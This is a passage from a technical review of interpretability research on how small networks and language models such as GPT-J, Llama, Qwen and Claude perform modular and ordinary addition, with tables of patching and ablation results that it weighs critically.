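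Their account also explains why networks learned one set of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs a set of only 5 points and the other needs 10, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues turn it into a computer program that proves a minimum accuracy for a trained network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every wrong one. It also calculates the greatest possible difference between the scores of the real and idealised networks. If the margin for an input is larger than this difference, the real network must get that input right. Running the network on all 14,400 inputs would give its exact accuracy, but an explanation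 that captures the network's structure should make a shorter calculation possible.

They applied this to 100 networks:

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The coset explanation alone | 0% | not reported |

The average of 50.4% combines two distinct groups. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the proposed explanation, for example by leaving out some of the required pairs of points. The proofs revealed these gaps, which a good average fit could have hidden.

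A guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high guarantee is strong evidence for one. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for the coset account themselves and concede that it may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing those interventions is therefore little evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have refuted it.

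### One abstract algorithm for all of them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers with no common factors. For 8+9 modulo 12, the answer leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, so it is 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 5, the only number in both lists.

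The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59 or 113, because primes can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency. With 113 numbers and a frequency of 14, for example, 0, 8 and 16, which all leave the same remainder after division by 8, lie within 6.4 degrees of each other. In the proposed algorithm, the neurons of each frequency respond when the answer is in a particular approximate coset. The network adds up their outputs, and the right answer is the one that belongs to the indicated approximate coset at every frequency.

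How many frequencies this takes depends on how clearly the right answer has to win. McCracken and colleagues prove that *m* randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)) / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

where *ρ* is the required probability of success and *δ* is the required lead, as a share of the highest possible score. For a 50% chance of a lead of at least a tenth, a network needs 4 frequencies when *n* is 113, 6 when it is 1,130, and 8 when it is 11,300. The number grows with the logarithm of *n*.

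The researchers examined MLPs and both Clock-type and Pizza-type transformers. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew almost logarithmically with the modulus *n*. First-layer neurons looked alike in all three kinds of network once the researchers had reordered the numbers to give every neuron the same frequency. In networks of up to four layers, they replaced the neurons' inputs with simple combinations of waves, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. When *n* was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

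The logarithmic rule doesn't hold for an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learns roughly *n*/2 frequencies, as He and colleagues' network did. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The evidence for a common template in modular addition is good, but the proposed extension to all groups is much less certain. McCracken and colleagues base the extension on the coset account of permutation networks, which Wu and colleagues found incomplete, and did not test any groups between cyclic groups and permutation groups. The template is also easier to satisfy because it is so general. It does not specify how a network combines *a* and *b*, so it can't predict that a Pizza network will be least confident when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle.

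### When two networks do the same thing

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Level of description | A Clock and a Pizza | Two Clocks with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Same | Same |
| Abstract algorithm | Same | Same |
| How the network combines *a* and *b* | Different | Same |
| Frequencies | Can differ | Can differ |
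| Individual neurons and weights | Different | Different |

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, from strong universality, in which they develop the same features and circuits. Their results supported only the weak form. Networks with the same data and architecture but different seeds learned different sets of matrices, and some learned more sets than others.

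The level of description that matters depends on what someone wants to predict or change. To predict the answers of a network that has mastered the task, it's enough to know that it adds modulo 113. The difference between Clock and Pizza matters if someone removes all but one circle from the embedding, because the Pizza then fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle and the Clock doesn't. To disable a particular frequency, a researcher has to know which frequencies that network learned, and these may differ from the ones learned with another seed. Language models also differ at this level. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used only wave-like directions to reproduce 84% of the effect of a full intervention on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, but 23% in Gemma 4 12B.

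## How language models add two numbers

Ordinary addition is harder for a network than modular addition in one respect, because the sum grows with the inputs instead of wrapping around. To add 36 and 59, the network must find that the sum ends in 5 and also choose between 85, 95 and 105, which requires either a carry or an estimate of the sum's size. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how transformers do this without writing out intermediate steps. Some of these accounts look more opposed than they are because the researchers studied different models and ranges of numbers.

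### Column addition from left to right

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a small transformer only to add. It had one layer and three attention heads, took two five-digit numbers digit by digit, and produced a six-digit answer. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorised the rest.

The network had to write the leading digit first, so it could not start with the ones, as the school method does. It worked out each digit just before writing it, using three columns. For the thousands digit, one head added the two thousands digits and ignored any carry. Another checked whether the hundreds digits added up to 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A third checked whether the tens digits produced a carry. That gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit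 for each, but they did not test this.

A column that adds up to 9 needs separate treatment because it passes on any carry from its right. In 45+55, the ones produce a carry, the tens add up to 9, and the carry moves on to the hundreds. The network got sums like this right. In 445+555, the carry has to pass through two columns that add up to 9 to reach the thousands. The heads that work on the thousands digit detect that the hundreds and tens each add up to 9, but they don't read the ones, where the carry starts. If the network follows the procedure exactly, it answers 000000 instead of 001000.

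Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from the algorithm, then found a high loss on such sums even though they had added extra examples of them to the training data. In random sums, the thousands digit depends on this kind of carry only about 0.5% of the time.

They also disabled each head by replacing its output with its average, then tested the network on sums without carries. Disabling the head that adds a digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08, as expected if those heads deal with carries. A second network, with a different seed and a slightly different answer format, had the same strengths and weaknesses.

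This is good evidence for how the heads divide the work in a single-layer network. Language models have dozens of layers, and many models read "36" and output "95" as single tokens, so they don't have to add column by column.

### Short waves for the last digit, long waves for the size

Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased as requests such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. Every number was a single token.

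Applying the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model had ended there, showed how the calculation progressed. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the highest-scoring number was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer, and the later layers corrected it.

The scores for all the number tokens can be split into waves of different periods. For 15+93, a wave of period 2 raises the score of every even number, and a wave of period 10 peaks at numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118. A wave of period 520 raises a broad range of numbers around 108. Adding up the five strongest waves gives a single highest peak, at 108. The long waves can be imprecise because they only need to separate 108 from numbers like 98 and 118, while the short waves separate it from closer numbers.

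Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention heads, the MLPs or both. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

When long waves were removed from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, usually with the right last digit. Removing short waves from the attention outputs led to answers that were off by less than 6.

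The number embeddings already contained the waves before the extra training. To see whether the waves mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it a pre-trained model's number embeddings and kept those fixed, it learned much faster and reached 100% with all five random seeds. Like the clamping experiments on induction heads, this experiment supplied one part and let the network learn the rest. Training on general text had produced that part without specific training on addition, though the text presumably included some arithmetic.

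### Numbers on a helix

Three models without extra training have similar waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia got 77.2% and Llama got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models represent a number *a* by a straight line and four circles, with periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. That makes nine quantities:

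*a*, together with cos(360° × *a*/*T*) and sin(360° × *a*/*T*) for each *T*.

A line and one circle make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each number is a step. The version with four circles is called a generalised helix.

The researchers tested the helix by patching GPT-J's activity. For example, they could run the model on 20+59 and replace its activity at the first number with the nine helix values for 36. If those values hold everything the model uses, the score for 95 should rise by as much as it does when they patch in the model's full activity for 36. The helix patch raised the score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the full patch. Patching with the nine directions that capture most of the variation in the model's activity raised it by 6.1, and patching with a polynomial raised it by 3.1. The helix's circles without its line gave 6.8, so the line adds little.

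In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, GPT-J adds by rotation, as small networks trained on modular addition do. Attention heads in layers 9–14 bring the helices for both numbers to the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles. A model that computed the sum in some other way and then represented it on a helix would pass the same tests, so they have much better evidence for the helix than for rotation. In Llama, the helix for the sum explained less of the output, and they think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm.

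In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to the same three models. They examined whether each quantity, such as the carry, has its own shape in the residual stream at the equals sign or inherits one from a related quantity. For instance, the last digit of a sum depends on the last digits of both numbers, so circles for those digits could make the sum's last digit appear to have its own circle.

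By this test, the shape was inherited in 81% of 1,330 cases from addition and multiplication. Only 46 cases passed all the tests, including one for an effect on the model's output. No answer digit or carry had its own shape, but this matters less because those quantities are functions of the others. The best-fitting shape was usually a helix whose radius changes with the number. On addition, removing the directions of one such shape lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. The smaller drop in Llama is consistent with the weaker evidence for the helix in that model.

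### Neurons with simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no single method of adding. They tested GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on the four basic operations. For their main model, Llama 3 8B, they used numbers and answers up to 1,000. By patching activations, they found that a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most of the model's performance.

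Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and most of the plots had a pattern a person could recognise. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. For 36+59, 95 is the only answer whose score would be raised by both a neuron for sums in the nineties and one for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the collection of neurons a "bag of heuristics".

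An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, but a match required an overlap of only 60% between the prompts that most activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern. Silencing neurons provided stronger evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons with one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fitted the pattern, and by less on other prompts. The model may still have answered many prompts correctly because several patterns support each answer. Silencing neurons from several patterns that fitted a prompt did far more damage than silencing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit.

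The account explains the model's mistakes less well. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the sums it got right, so the mistakes don't seem to come from too few patterns applying. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the sums it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the neurons across checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B. Between steps 23,000 and 143,000, more and more neurons took on their final patterns. At every checkpoint, silencing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the model did not seem to be relying on an earlier method. They conclude that the mechanism emerged steadily. But they started at step 23,000 because it was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so their data show how training refined an existing ability. That ability could have appeared suddenly before then.

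### Rough size and exact digits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36+59. They used the method of Ameisen and colleagues, which replaces a model's MLPs with components that are easier to interpret and are trained to imitate the originals. Tracing one prompt through this replacement model produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which components contributed to the output.

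The graph for 36+59 has separate paths for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. If the rough path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5. The model can therefore reach 95 without an explicit carry, as long as its estimate is good enough to exclude 85 and 105.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described adding the columns and carrying the 1. A model can learn to write that explanation from the many that people have written, whatever method it uses to add, so its description is poor evidence about its algorithm. The graph is better evidence, but it covers only one prompt, and the replacement model only approximates Claude.

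Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) found signs that models treat every digit separately, not just the last one. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on three-digit addition and subtraction. These models output a three-digit answer as one token, so the format doesn't force them to work digit by digit.

The researchers looked for the neurons whose activity best distinguished the calculations in one column, such as 7+1 from 1+2, and patched only those. In one example, they ran the model on 347+231, which is 578, and patched in the ones-digit neurons from 261+512, which is 773. The model's answer changed to 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

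The patch did not always work this cleanly. The table shows how often it changed the answer exactly as intended on addition problems.

| Digit patched | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

In the largest model, it failed more often than it succeeded. The digit circuits were also very large. In Llama 3 8B, they together included about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The figures measure different things, because a neuron's activity can vary with a digit even if the answer hardly depends on that neuron.

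These patching experiments used only sums without carries. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues patched the ones-digit neurons from 347+415, where 7+5 produces a carry, into 347+231. The patch raised the probability of 572, which has the new ones digit but no carry, much more than that of 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

### Carries as a matter of degree

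In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time, handles carries. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, so a carry could be 0, 1 or 2.

They define a quantity called the carry potential, which measures how close the columns to the right come to producing the next carry. Let *r*₁ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Then the carry potential is

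Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

and the carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number.

In 123+392+136, the hundreds digits add up to 5, the tens digits to 14 and the ones digits to 11. For the hundreds digit of the answer, the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6. The full answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential Φ with a small error, then rounds the estimate down to get the carry. When Φ is 1.51, only an error of about half a unit would change the carry. In 123+332+143, the tens add up to 9 and the ones to 8, so Φ is 0.98 and the correct carry into the hundreds is 0. An overestimate of 0.02 would make the carry 1, and the model would write 698 instead of 598.

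If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and *δ* is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

*Q*(*δ*/*σ*) + *Q*((1 − *δ*)/*σ*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the chance that a bell-curve value lies more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. One term covers missed carries and the other covers false ones. Wen and colleagues estimated *σ* at about 0.05. With that value, the chance of a mistake is 34% at a potential of 0.98, 2.3% at 1.1 and practically zero at 1.51. Qwen's mistakes followed this pattern fairly well. They were most common near whole numbers and rarest halfway between them, and the formula explained about 80% of the variation in the error rate.

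There is also evidence that the carry is the weak point. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the last layer, then recalculated each digit from the two readings, getting it right 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they replaced the carry reading with the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they replaced the column sum reading with the true sum.

It is less certain that the model has a noisy, continuous estimate. A model that calculated only one column ahead and guessed any carry from further right would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers, because the unknown carry can add at most 0.2 to the potential and so seldom matters elsewhere. This alternative is realistic, since Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work in which models calculated only one digit beyond the one they were writing.

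Comparing error rates at potentials of 0.92 and 0.98 can distinguish the two explanations. At both potentials, the next column adds up to 9 and receives no carry. If the model looks only one column ahead, it should make mistakes equally often at both, but the noise formula predicts error rates of about 5% at 0.92 and 34% at 0.98.

Wen and colleagues also intervened on the last layer, pushing its activity along a line from typical cases with a carry of 1 and output 4 to typical cases with a carry of 2 and output 5. Cases near the boundary switched digits after a smaller push than typical ones did. But that direction also separates outputs 4 and 5, and by the last layer the model has little left to do except choose the output, so the push might have changed the choice of digit without changing any estimate of the carry. A similar intervention in the layers where the model first combines the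 columns would be more convincing.

### Which accounts conflict

The accounts largely agree that the calculation happens at the equals sign and, in models with many layers, around the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found that information about the two numbers reaches the equals sign at about layers 15 and 16 of 32, and Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer there from layer 16 onwards. In GPT-J, the sum forms in layers 14–18 of 28. Interventions by Kumar and colleagues usually did the most damage at the middle layer and almost none at layer 4. Even the one-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied used nothing it had computed before the equals sign.

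Several of the proposed mechanisms describe the same thing. The table shows how three accounts would describe some of what a model needs to work out about 36+59.

| Information about the sum | As waves | As heuristics | As digit circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It ends in 5 | Period 10 and its fractions | A neuron for answers ending in 5 | Ones |
| It is odd | Period 2 | A neuron for odd answers | Ones |
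| It is in the nineties | Long periods | A neuron for answers from 90 to 99 | Tens |

Some direct evidence supports this overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 1% of GPT-J's neurons that mattered most for addition and replaced their inputs with combinations of waves and straight lines. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the strongest neurons in their digit circuits and found patterns like those in the bag of heuristics, such as answers in the nine hundreds in the hundreds circuit. They looked at only a small sample and call the result preliminary.

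The rotation and bag-of-heuristics explanations differ mainly in whether the neurons follow one rule. If a model adds by rotation, the same rule should apply to every pair of numbers, perhaps with some loss of precision. A bag of heuristics can have gaps, and Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons with a pattern such as "the first number is even" stay inactive for certain even numbers. The quarter of GPT-J's performance that the fitted waves don't account for might come from such gaps, or from fitting too few waves.

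Researchers also disagree about which parts of the model do the adding. Zhou and colleagues assign the exact last digit mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, as well as Nikankin and colleagues, find that MLPs do most of the calculation. The findings may differ because the teams studied different models, or because attention passes on the answer without calculating it. In GPT-J, some late attention heads take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it to the output. If GPT-2 XL, which Zhou and colleagues studied, has similar heads, filtering their output would damage the last digit even though the MLPs had calculated it.

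The conflict over the tens digit is harder to resolve. In the graph of Claude, the rough size of the whole sum determines the tens digit, so the carry needs no separate treatment. In the account of Baeumel and colleagues, the tens have their own circuit and the carry comes from elsewhere. In their carry test, a model that combined the rough size of 578 with a patched last digit of 2 should prefer 582 to 572, because 582 is closer. Answers like 572 increased on average, which favours separate digits, but the 200 test pairs had many combinations of digits, and the closer answer was not always the one with the carry. Sorting the results by each answer's distance from the original sum would make this a proper test of the two accounts, at least for Llama.

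Kantamneni and Tegmark also explain mistakes differently from Wen and colleagues. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. They suspected missed carries, which would make answers that are 10 too low more common when the ones digits produce a carry, but they found no such pattern. They instead attribute the errors to the last stage, where GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so that when the correct answer is 95, 85 and 105 score nearly as well.

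Missed and false carries nevertheless fit Qwen's mistakes well. The two findings are compatible if GPT-J, which outputs the whole number at once, has no separate carry to miss. An error of one in the tens digit makes the whole number wrong by ten. In both models, the exact part of the calculation is usually right, and the mistake is in the part that depends on size.

The size of the mistakes is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues found that all the wrong answers they collected from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by multiples of 10. They suggest that those models also use waves, but column addition with missed carries would produce the same kind of error.

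### Addition done badly, or another function

Quirke and Barez's network comes closest to computing a function other than addition. The procedure they describe gives the correct sum unless a carry has to pass through two or more columns whose digits add up to 9. It also determines which sums go wrong and what the wrong answers should be, so someone who didn't know the network was meant to add could reasonably say that it correctly computes the function this procedure defines.

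Nobody has found such a function for Qwen. Its weights are fixed, so the same prompt always produces the same scores. The "noise" in the estimate of Φ therefore stands for everything that affects the estimate but isn't in the formula, not for randomness. The model does compute some fixed function that differs from addition on certain sums, but the formula gives only the chance that the model will get a particular sum wrong, and no one has a shorter description of the exceptions than a list of them.

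"Addition with imprecise carries" is therefore the more useful description of Qwen. It explains where mistakes cluster and fits the probe results, in which the column sums are usually right even when the final digit is wrong. But it assumes that addition is the standard, since Wen and colleagues trained their probes on the true column sums and carries. If Qwen turned out to look only one column ahead, it would be better described as following a procedure like the small network's, with predictable exceptions.

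These descriptions may not hold beyond the numbers tested. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers from 0 to 99, and GPT-J's linear representation of a number's size breaks sharply at 100. They infer that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The helix is therefore little evidence that GPT-J adds 136 and 259 the same way it adds 36 and 59, or that it computes the same function for both.

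## How an adder is connected to other parts

A language model that can add 6 and 8 could use the same adder to find the month six months after August, if other parts of the network turn months into numbers and numbers back into months. The adder would then help produce 14 in one task and February in another. If abilities arise when existing parts connect, finished models should contain parts that serve several tasks.

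### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They found that Llama adds 6 to 8, because August is the eighth month, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Earlier findings had suggested that it might instead move August halfway round a circle of twelve months, because language models arrange the months in a circle and small networks trained on modular addition add by rotation.

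Llama's mistakes suggest that it doesn't add months by rotating around a twelve-month circle. If it did, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January, since both are a third of a turn. But Llama gets the November problem wrong much more often, because the sum goes past 12.

| Size of the sum | Months correct | Weekdays correct | Hours correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one cycle (12, 7 or 24) | 100% | 95% | 100% |
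| Between one and two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Between two and three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

Llama also doesn't seem to have a general method for modular addition. It did worse when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 than on the equivalent questions about weekdays, months and hours.

### Finding where the sum is

The researchers looked for the sum in a subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream that together carry one piece of information. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, and for months they searched only for subspaces of at most eight directions.

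Suppose they want the directions that carry the starting month. They run the model on "two months after April" and on "six months after October". They then change the first run so that it matches the second along the candidate directions only. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two residual streams, the changed stream is

*h*₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*₂ − *R*ᵀ*h*₁),

where the columns of *R* are the directions and *R*ᵀ*h* measures how far *h* extends along each. If the directions carry the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer "December", two months after October. A training procedure adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make such predictions come true as often as possible. The researchers used 3,584 pairs of questions for the search and 512 others to test the result, all drawn from questions that Llama answered correctly.

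They repeated the search at every layer for the offset (the "two" in "two months after") and for the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month with 93% success and the offset with 98%. Just after it, success with the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could change the answer with 85% success. The MLP in that layer therefore seems to combine the two inputs. They searched separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and found the same change at the same layer. The two inputs were harder to separate for ordinary sums, with success rates of only 62% and 64%.

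The circle of months exists at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where Llama computes the answer, the researchers could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the inputs.

### Patching between sums and months

These results show where the calculation happens, but not that it yields 14. To test whether it does, Feucht and colleagues patched between tasks, using the answer directions they had found for both tasks.

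They first inserted the values from "6+8=" into a question about months. When they did this at layer 18, Llama answered "February" whatever the question was. Across all sums of up to 24, this worked about as often as Llama correctly answers the corresponding month questions unaided. It also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours. The later layers can evidently convert the sum from an ordinary addition into a month.

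They then patched in the opposite direction. When they inserted the values from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, Llama answered 14. The patch never made it name a month. Questions whose answer is March gave 3 or 15, depending on the starting month and offset, whereas addition modulo 12 would have given the same result for both. Counting answers exactly 100 too high, Llama gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases.

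Those stray answers tend to be off by 100. For example, a patch that should give 14 also raises the probability of 114, sometimes enough to make 114 the most likely answer. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama leaves out the hundreds digit because it never needs one for months, weekdays or hours. This fits with how Llama represents the sum, using waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These all divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point in every wave's cycle. The model needs something else to tell them apart, such as a longer wave or a direct measure of size, and a question about months may not provide it.

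Patching can also show where a failure occurs. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching activations from such questions into a sum produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases the adder worked and the conversion to a month failed, which a test of the final answer alone would not show.

Training included no patches from one task to another, so it could not have tuned the directions to make these patches succeed. Their success is therefore better evidence than success within a single task. The evidence for weekdays is less clear. Patching a weekday question into a sum gave numbers 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They do not claim to understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

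In that experiment, the researchers trained probes on ordinary additions to read the sum's position on each circle, then used the probes' directions to change the waves in questions about months. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, and moving the waves to the positions for 6 should make Llama answer "June". On average the answers moved as intended, but the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, and the change mostly failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The later layers therefore use the waves, but probably use other information too.

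### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output in layer 18 falls within the answer directions, and chose a cut-off by eye. For addition, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer) passed. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

Each of the 28 neurons responds to sums at regular intervals, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. For example, one neuron of period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, which have sums of 13, 13 and 33. For four hours after 18:00, each neuron of period 5 writes its own direction to the period-5 circle, and together these directions point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Neurons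 of the other periods combine in the same way on their own circles.

The shortest waves, with period 2, help the model distinguish the correct month from the months next to it. Only two neurons have this period, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers silenced both, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

The neurons' design also suggests how they combine two numbers, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. Each neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results, which could supply the multiplication that rotation needs. When the question is about hours, one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the offset in 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary addition, the task the neurons are named for, both weighted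 sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so the evidence for this separation is weakest there.

The table gives Llama's accuracy without the 28 neurons, and with those 28 left working while all the others in layer 18 are silent.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
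| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Removing 28 neurons from Llama does far more damage than removing the thousands of others in the same layer. These neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. On questions about the weekday of a deadline, Llama got 41% right with them and 22% without them.

But the 28 neurons are only part of the adder. The tests left every other layer intact, including those that bring the numbers together and those that turn the sum into an answer. The model also keeps much of its accuracy without the 28 neurons, so others must contribute or compensate. When only the 28 were working in their layer, most of the extra mistakes came from sums of two large numbers, and the researchers suspect that their cut-off missed some neurons with long periods.

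A larger gap in the account is how Llama gets from 14 to February. It might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 14 goes with February and 15 with March. The researchers did not study this step, and they tested only one model, on questions that count forwards. In Gemma 4 12B, wave-like directions account for much less of the answer, so its adder may work differently even if it serves as many tasks.

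### Adding one more

In Llama's questions about months, the wording of the question specifies what to do with the sum. A model can also infer an additional step from examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Following the examples gives 7, while ordinary arithmetic gives 6. All six models they tested learned to add the extra one to some extent, and did so more reliably with more examples. With eight examples, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 were nearly perfect. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not have copied it.

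The researchers traced the extra step in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on two prompts, one with ordinary sums as examples and one with sums that were one too high. They then copied the output of a single head from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, and let the change affect only one destination, such as the final scores or another head. This method, called path patching, reveals the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. If the answer moves from 7 back towards 6, that path carried information about the extra step.

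They found three groups of heads and propose that these work as follows:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model prepares the answer 2.
2. At the next token, which is 3, heads in the first group attend back to the equals sign and register that the answer is one higher than the model had prepared.
3. At the last equals sign, heads in the second group attend to the answers in the examples and bring back the instruction to add one.
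4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the sum of 3 and 3, and the model answers 7.

The second and third steps have the same structure as an induction circuit, but the heads pass on an operation instead of a token, so Ye and colleagues call the second group function induction heads. Path patching provides evidence for the connections between the groups, but the claim that the first group registers a discrepancy is an interpretation of where those heads attend.

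With 16 examples, Gemma answered 86% of off-by-one problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a prompt demonstrating ordinary addition, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The experiment changes the instruction that the heads carry rather than just removing it, but it still shows that the adder can run unchanged while a separate set of heads determines what happens to its result.

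Each head supplies only part of the instruction to add one. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a prompt in which the model only had to repeat a digit. One head raised the score of the next digit, another raised the scores of all larger digits, a third lowered the score of the digit itself, and a fourth lowered the score of the digit below. The combined output of nine heads made the model favour the next digit.

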